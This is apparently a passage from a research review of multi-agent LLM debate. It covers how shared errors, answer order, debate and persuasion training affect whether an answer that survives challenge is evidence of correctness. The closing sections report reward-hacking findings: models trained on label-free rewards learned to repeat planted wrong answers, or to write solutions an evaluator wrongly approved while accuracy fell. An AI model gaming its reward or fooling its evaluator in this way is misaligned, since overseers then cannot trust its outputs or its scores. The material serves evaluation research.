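If shared errors are common, agreement among agents can't safely replace a challenge. Ding tested agreement using 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three GPT-4.1 models. For each question, they drew 50 answers and measured what share agreed with the majority. The rank correlation between this share and whether the majority was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. So agreement was always some evidence of correctness, but often weak evidence. On the science questions in GPQA, the evidence was weakest for the largest model, whose answers agreed with each other most.

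In a smaller check, models from different companies also made the same errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Ding expected about five matches by chance, given how often each model picked each letter. The result was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 and less clear for Claude Opus 4.7. All four models were wrong on six questions, though Ding notes that a few GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled.

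Some of this agreement comes from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases. An easy precaution would be to give each agent the options in a different order and match their answers by text. If a shared error comes from a preference for certain positions, the agents would then tend to disagree and could challenge one another.

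Agreement is still useful for deciding how much computation to use. In a simulation by Ding, a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy. The rule works because further samples from the same model would rarely change the majority, whether the majority is right or wrong.

### How debate makes errors more alike

Agents' errors become even more correlated after they read one another's answers. The table shows results from *Who Convinced Whom?* after three rounds, and the paper's reflection runs serve as the control for unanimous errors.

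| Model | Accuracy, debate minus initial vote | Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

The gain in accuracy for Llama could be due to chance, while unanimous errors increased in all three models.

Debate mostly spread the answer that already had the most support. Among groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, 73–83% settled on the initial majority's answer. After twelve rounds, 94–99% of groups that initially disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection.

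The paper's figures of 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters imply that the correlation between the agents' correctness at that point was 0.90 to 0.97. After reflection, it was only about 0.2 to 0.4. Unanimous errors also increased, so the agents were not just converging on correct answers. A high correlation alone would not be harmful, because agents that always persuaded one another of the truth would also be right and wrong together.

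This is a reason to measure survival rates against challengers' original answers, written before any debate. If agent A has given up 246, B and C will never see the objection that 3 × 27 is 81. SVR-MAD selects challengers by their original answers, which avoids part of this problem. A program that selects challengers from the latest round of an ordinary debate will find fewer and fewer dissenters as the debate continues.

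### Assigning an opponent

A program can ensure that every answer faces opposition by assigning one agent to argue against it. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Completing Missing Annotation* for relevance labelling, the task of deciding whether a passage supports an answer to a search query. Two copies of Llama-3.3-70B started from opposite assigned positions, read each other's arguments, and could switch sides. If they agreed within two rounds, the program accepted their label. Otherwise, it referred the case to a person.

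The accepted labels had a balanced accuracy of 95.2%, averaged over relevant and irrelevant passages, and only 3.5% of cases went to a person. A single copy of the model reached 73.9%, but its prompt forbade any explanation, while the debaters had to quote evidence and justify their labels. Part of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning about the passage rather than from opposition.

Telling agents to object didn't remove the errors they shared. Ban and colleagues took 651 cases in which the agents agreed after one round and had the agents continue debating through a fifth. The rate of wrong consensus was 5.0% after the first round, 3.9% after the second and 5.1% after the fifth. The dip was only about seven cases and may be noise, and there is no sign that agents find the remaining errors by debating longer. About 96% of the initial agreements lasted to the end. An agent told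 to object may not know what is wrong if it has the same knowledge as the agent it challenges.

Using four copies instead of two didn't help either. Balanced accuracy on the accepted labels was 94.3%, and the share of cases that needed a person rose to 11.2%.

### Mixing model families

Choosing challengers from different model families may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, measuring false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept as true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% instead of 9.8%. With another type of probe, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but false agreement was slightly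 higher across families, at 8.9% instead of 8.4%.

The benefit is so small because only about half of the false agreement came from the correlation term in the joint-error formula. The rest was the product of the two error rates, which mixing families does not reduce. Individual pairs differed much more, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%, so model family is a poor guide to choosing a pair.

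Using a more diverse but less accurate challenger can make it more likely that both models are wrong. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so both are wrong 5.5% of the time. Replacing one with a model that is wrong 20% of the time lowers that rate only if the correlation falls below 0.29. The weaker model will probably also argue less well, which this calculation doesn't account for.

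Ban and colleagues found such a trade-off. Llama tended to label too many passages relevant and Qwen too many irrelevant, and pairing them reduced both biases. But the mixed pairs reached 92.3% and 93.7%, depending on which model argued for relevance, while two copies of Llama reached 95.2% and two copies of Qwen 89.0%. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, mixed panels did better than identical ones, so mixing can help. The best way to choose a combination is to measure accuracy and joint errors on questions with known answers, rather than assume that models with different names make independent errors.

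### What contradictions reveal without labels

The consistency floor can prove that two models share some errors even when no answer key is available. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. In one pair, the claims are that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both claims have accepted the same false one. The floor is the share of pairs on which this happens, and the rate of false agreement must be at least that high.

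In an example from the paper, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those, both models also accept the true statement, so false agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. The other four errors go undetected because, in each, at least one model gives consistent answers, accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one.

The floor doesn't count shared errors like the one in the arithmetic example. Agents B and C would accept "the result is 256" and reject "the result is not 256". They don't contradict themselves, so the floor is zero even though both are wrong. The same verdicts would be correct if the result were 256, so no other count of the models' verdicts could distinguish a shared error from a shared correct answer without further assumptions.

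The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends heavily on how the models answer. When the models answered yes or no, the share was 71–98%, largely because they said yes too often and so contradicted themselves. After the researchers corrected for this bias, it was 30–78%. For probes trained on both statements of each pair, it was as low as 5% on one dataset. The floor therefore accounts for less when models answer more consistently, and a low floor is no evidence that shared errors are rare. The guarantee also fails if a badly written pair contains two true statements.

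Gorbett and colleagues also tried to identify which agreed claims a person should check. They ranked these claims by the less certain probe's distance from its decision threshold and examined the closest 10%. Of these, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. A debate system could use such a ranking to send some unanimous answers for review, but it would need labelled claims to train the probes and access to the models' activations.

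### Challengers with outside evidence

A challenger that looks something up can raise an objection even when every agent has the same mistaken belief. In the arithmetic example, a calculator that returns 81 for 3 × 27 shows that 256 is wrong, however many agents gave that answer.

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to fact-checking. One agent searched a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searched the live web. After each round, both agents could write a new search query in response to their opponent's answer. If they didn't agree on an answer within three rounds, a third agent decided. The system also computes a "stability score", but this measures how well an answer fits the retrieved documents and the question, not whether the agent keeps it.

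The table compares versions of the system by the percentage of claims they classified correctly. Each dataset contributed 200 claims.

| Debaters' evidence | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVERITEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Both search Wikipedia | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 |
| Both search the web | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 |
| One searches each | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 |

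Giving both agents the same source raised average accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and giving them different sources added about 8 more. The second gain is more relevant here, because all three versions with search had outside evidence and only its variety changed. With 200 claims, each figure has a margin of error of roughly six or seven points, so the differences on single datasets are uncertain. However, the version with two sources was the most accurate on all four datasets.

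These results support outside evidence as a remedy, but they don't show that it works by reducing shared errors. Jeong and colleagues report accuracy, not how often both agents gave the same wrong answer. Two sources may just be more likely than one to contain the relevant document. The web search may also have found pages that discuss the claim being tested, which would make the task easier than it would be with a new claim. Different search tools don't guarantee independent evidence either, since a web page may repeat a mistake from Wikipedia. A direct test would count how often both agents start with the same wrong answer under each arrangement, and how often an agent with a wrong answer keeps it when the challenger brings a document that agent hasn't seen.

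## How an agent can score high without being right

An agent that never changes its answer has a survival rate of 1 on every question, whether or not the answer is correct. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found this behavior in OLMo-2 7B, a small open-weight model, when its answers were challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the model had to give an option letter immediately, it kept every answer, although only about 59% of its answers to MMLU questions were correct. When it could write a full reply first, it gave up 19.7% of its correct answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones. Keeping an answer was evidence of correctness only in the second case, where the survival rate was lower but the model changed wrong answers more often than correct ones.

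### Two agents with misleading scores

Suppose two hypothetical agents, A and B, each answer 100 questions, get 60 right, and face one challenge to each answer.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers kept | 57 of 60 (95%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Wrong answers kept | 36 of 40 (90%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All answers kept | 93 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survival rate | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Kept answers that are correct | 57 of 93 (61%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |

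A's survival rate is more than four times B's, but A's kept answers are barely more reliable than its answers were before the challenge. The likelihood ratio is 1.06 for A and 2.67 for B.

Ranking the two agents by survival rate can therefore pick the wrong answer. Suppose they disagree on a new question, exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be right. A keeps its answer in all five of its debates and B keeps its answer in four of five, so A has the higher survival rate and the program returns A's answer. If the debates are independent, these results have a 2.2% chance of occurring when A is right and a 24.2% chance when B is right, so B has about a 92% chance of being right. This is because A often keeps an answer five times whether or not it is correct, while B very rarely keeps a wrong answer four times. Real debates are not fully independent, so the true figure would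 be closer to 50%.

### Instructions and training that reward holding firm

The most direct way to raise a survival rate is to train the agent not to change its answers. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer over up to four rounds. They fine-tuned each model on 400 cases in which a model had started with the right answer and then switched to the wrong one. For comparison, they gave the models without this fine-tuning a system prompt to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments". The table shows resistance, which is 100% minus the percentage of answers that changed from right to wrong.

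| Model | No intervention | Instruction only | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini almost never change its answer under challenge, but it hardly affected three of the other models. The training method may explain part of this difference, since GPT-4o-mini was trained through OpenAI's own service and the open-weight models were trained with a technique that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The instruction alone was nearly as effective as fine-tuning for GPT-4o-mini and more effective for both Llama models. A high survival rate can therefore come from one sentence in a system prompt that the observer may never see.

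These figures don't show whether any model became better at judging arguments. Every message argued for a false claim, and the measure counts only correct answers that a model abandons, so a model that ignored every message would score 100%.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) challenged correct answers with arguments for a wrong option and wrong answers with arguments for the right one, three times each. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, using pairs of responses in which one was marked as better. Resist-only training rewarded the model for refuting misleading arguments. Balanced training also rewarded it for accepting valid corrections. The keep rates and ratios below are calculated from their results. The ratios are lower limits because changes from one wrong answer to another are not counted.

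| Questions | Training | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept, at most | Likelihood ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | None | 3.4% | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Resist-only | 93.4% | 85.7% | 1.09 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Balanced | 26.5% | 10.6% | 2.5 |
| Safety (SALAD-Bench) | None | 5.8% | 28.4% | 0.21 |
| Safety (SALAD-Bench) | Resist-only | 99.3% | 98.8% | 1.01 |
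| Safety (SALAD-Bench) | Balanced | 86.0% | 29.7% | 2.9 |

If wrong answers changed only to correct ones, resist-only training raised the survival rate on the knowledge questions from −0.96 to 0.77, while the share of kept answers that were correct fell from 61% to 38%, barely above the model's accuracy before any challenge. On the safety questions, the untrained model gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones, so keeping an answer may even have been evidence against it. The ratio of the rate at which the model kept correct answers to the rate at which it kept wrong ones moved close to 1 with resist-only training, from above on the knowledge questions and from below on the safety questions. The trained model kept nearly all its answers on both sets, so keeping an answer was almost no evidence that it was correct.

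*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) had earlier reported the same damage. It tested models on dialogues in which they should have accepted half the challenges. Training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist persuasion doubled the rate at which it kept correct answers, from 27.1% to 54.7%, but cut the rate at which it accepted correct alternatives from 59.2% to 19.4%. Balanced training brought both rates to just over 60%.

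Balanced training doesn't always work this well. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* trained four models on both goals together, but for each model, the goals did not improve together on one to three of the four datasets. The two behaviours may be hard to separate because they depend on many of the same model components. Lee found something similar by adding a fixed vector to the activations of Qwen3-4B. At one setting, the model stopped giving up correct answers (6.1% to 0%), but it also nearly stopped correcting wrong ones (13.8% to 1.5%).

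Even an agent that accepts corrections well may not be weighing the arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined what determined whether their balanced model switched answers. The probabilities the model assigned to the two competing answers were enough to predict its decision in 96% of cases, and how confident each side sounded added almost nothing to the prediction. If other agents decide in the same way, a survival count largely repeats the information in the token probabilities.

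### Weak challengers and short records

Weak challenges raise the survival rate and make it less informative. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model saw its own earlier reasoning and answer, followed by a note that favoured a wrong answer if the model had been right and the correct answer if it had been wrong. On questions where advice could make a difference, the model kept 98.1% of its correct answers and up to 76.7% of its wrong ones after a bare note, so correct answers survived at least 1.28 times as often as wrong ones. When the note included a rationale, the model kept 79.5% of its correct answers and at most 28.6% of its wrong ones, which raised the ratio to at least 2.8.

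Challengers can also be weak because they know no more than the receiver. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) reports debates between three copies of Llama-3.1-70B on hard maths problems. In the first round of revision, only 12.3% of answers changed, which corresponds to a survival rate of 0.75. When an honest gpt-oss-120b agent replaced one copy, 42.2% changed and the survival rate fell to 0.16. Most of the additional changes were corrections, which rose from 1.3% to 27.3% of all answers. The copies had looked steady largely because none of them could show the others what was wrong. Deliberately misleading peers also distort the score, because they can persuade agents to abandon correct answers, which lowers those agents' scores.

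Whoever chooses the challengers can influence the result. Picking the most effective arguments raised flip rates in *Who Flips?*, and picking the least effective would presumably lower them. A fixed rule leaves less room for this. Jiang and colleagues, for example, select the highest-scoring agents that disagree. On hard questions, however, the highest-scoring challenger may be a confident agent with another wrong answer.

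A score based on too few debates can be too high or too low by chance. These errors cancel on average, but a program that selects the agent with the best record favors agents that got lucky, so the selected agent's score tends to be too high.

### Failing to take in the objection

An agent can also keep its answer because it never properly considers the objection. In Lee's experiments, limiting the length of the reply had this effect. The table shows how Qwen3-4B responded to "Are you sure?" on the same 1,000 MMLU questions. The survival rates assume that wrong answers changed only to correct ones.

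| Longest reply allowed | Correct answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Survival rate | Likelihood ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | 0.53 | 1.52 |

With the shorter reply limit, the model usually had to answer before it had finished reasoning. More of its answers survived challenge, but survival was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. A developer who shortens replies to save money could cause this without noticing, and the higher scores would look like an improvement.

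Other causes aren't visible in the settings. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about climate change, vaccines and evolution, while the user expressed varying degrees of doubt about the scientific consensus. When the user was strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama asserted the consensus about three times as often. Qwen asserted it moderately more often, in a softer tone, and Mistral's answers hardly changed. None of the three moved towards treating the consensus as one opinion among several, so a score based only on whether a model kept its position would have rated them all as stable.

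Cheon then trained linear probes on each model's activations to detect whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best probes were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Qwen represented the scepticism internally and held its position, whereas Mistral largely failed to represent it. Cheon calls Qwen's robustness active and Mistral's accidental, and argues that behaviour alone can't distinguish the two.

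Two agents can both keep an answer in every debate, one because it found the flaw in the objection and the other because the objection had no effect on it. This general point is sound, but the evidence about these particular models is weaker. A probe may succeed by detecting sceptical wording, which would not show that the model weighed the argument. Cheon also tested whether the activations caused the behaviour by copying them from one conversation into another, but the result was inconclusive. Active robustness did not last any better either. Over five turns of mounting pressure, Qwen's assertiveness fell the most, while Mistral eventually responded by asserting the consensus more strongly.

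That last result also suggests a partial remedy, which is to vary the challenges. A single type of challenge can't distinguish an agent that understands from one that doesn't notice the challenge, but the two may behave differently when its length, subject or strength changes. Observers can make these changes even if they can't inspect the model's activations.

Changing a response doesn't prove that the agent understood the criticism either. *Seq@K* (2026) describes revisions in which GPT-5.2 changed parts of a response that nobody had criticised and failed the same criterion on all five attempts.

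### Agreeable agents that score too low

Conversely, agents that give in too easily get low survival rates for their correct answers, so a program that ranks by survival passes those answers over. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested how easily models give in, using engineering problems about forces in structures. A student presented correct work but insisted it was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5%, and the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash 50%. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), DeepSeek kept only 57–69% of its correct answers when a user asked for clarification, depending on the form of the request.

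A kept answer can be evidence of correctness even when the agent's score is low. Before training, the Llama model tested by Tan and colleagues had a survival rate of about −0.96 on the knowledge questions, but it was at least 2.7 times as likely to keep a correct answer as a wrong one. It kept only about 2% of its answers, though, so this evidence would rarely be available. A gentler challenge might suit such an agent better, provided that it still makes the agent abandon more wrong answers than correct ones.

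### Defences and their costs

The basic defence is to use questions with known answers and measure separately how often an agent keeps its correct answers and how often it keeps its wrong ones. This exposes agent A immediately. It can take many questions to collect enough mistakes, since a model that is right 95% of the time has to answer about 1,000 questions to make 50 mistakes. Familiar questions may also make the agent look firmer than it will be in use. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, most models defended correct work less reliably on original problems than on textbook ones, though the benchmark did not test whether the models had seen the textbook problems in training.

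Planting wrong starting answers is a faster way to get mistakes. The researcher inserts a wrong answer into the conversation as the agent's own, then checks whether a good argument persuades the agent to abandon it. But a planted answer may look less plausible to the agent than its own mistakes do. If agent A gave up 70% of planted errors, its likelihood ratio would appear to be 3.2, although it keeps 90% of the errors it makes itself. Wrong answers that the same model sometimes gives when sampled repeatedly are better to plant than arbitrary ones, but the results still need checking against a smaller set of natural mistakes.

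Fixing the challengers before seeing any results prevents a developer from choosing easy ones and lets two agents face the same arguments. Tan and colleagues prepared three messages per question in advance for each of six persuasion techniques in each of two directions, or about 81,000 messages for 2,246 questions. But a fixed set goes out of date. The arguments may become too weak for newer models, and once public they can end up in training data, so a developer would need to keep some private and replace them from time to time.

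Some of the challenges should be valid, because an agent that never changes its answer gets the best score in a test made up only of bad arguments. Adding valid corrections penalizes stubbornness, as it did in the tests by Tan and colleagues and by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues. Each correction needs a reliable answer and an argument that supports it, which are easy to produce for arithmetic but hard for specialist questions. The share of valid challenges also affects the overall survival rate, because an ideal agent would change its answer more often when more of them are valid. Reporting separate rates for valid and invalid challenges avoids this problem.

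Finally, the calibration must be repeated whenever the model or the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues found that misleading arguments on safety questions overturned 44% of correct answers from Qwen2-7B and 75% from its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. Apparently harmless prompt changes can have an even larger effect. When Huang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence along with each answer, its resistance on hate-speech questions fell from 61.1% to 4.9%. Asking agents for their confidence before a debate may therefore change the survival rates measured later. Each recalibration requires collecting mistakes again, and hosted models can change without the user's knowledge, so a sensible minimum is to run a small set of test challenges at regular intervals.

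### What would happen if training rewarded survival

A developer might be tempted to use the survival rate as a reward in training, because it needs no answer key. There is a strong argument that this would weaken it as evidence. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are correct, and $k_c$ and $k_w$ the keep rates for correct and wrong answers. The average reward is then

$$p(2k_c-1)+(1-p)(2k_w-1).$$

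An agent's stability score increases with the rates at which it keeps its correct and incorrect answers under challenge. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent keeps every answer, but the likelihood ratio is then also 1, so keeping an answer is no evidence that it is correct.

Agent B shows how strong the incentive to keep wrong answers would be. Its survival rate is 0.20, so it could gain at most 0.80. Most of that gain, 0.56, would come from keeping all its wrong answers, and the other 0.24 from keeping all its correct ones. The reward also favours accuracy, since B keeps correct answers more often, but answering every question correctly would raise its survival rate only to 0.60 if its keep rates stayed the same. Never changing an answer would raise it to 1.00 and is probably easier to learn.

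No published experiment appears to have tested this argument by training agents on the survival rate itself. The closest evidence is the resist-only training by Tan and colleagues, which rewarded the model only for defending correct answers. The model still learned to keep nearly all its wrong answers, and a survival reward would directly encourage it to do so.

Experiments with other rewards that need no answer key, or that favour repetition, also suggest that an agent can score high without being right. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) rewarded a model for repeating a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation, and an automatic prompt-writing method produced instructions to repeat earlier answers regardless of the facts. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) examines training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority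 of its own samples. Such training tends to concentrate the model on whichever answer was most common at the start. Adding a general incentive to explore can keep the correct answer among the samples, but an incentive that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained with rewards based on an evaluator's judgments of its solutions, again without an answer key. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write solutions that the evaluator wrongly approved. Including known answers for 1% to 10% of the prompts prevented the drop. Including known answers might also protect a survival reward, but some would have to be for questions that the agent first gets wrong, with a reward for changing its answer.
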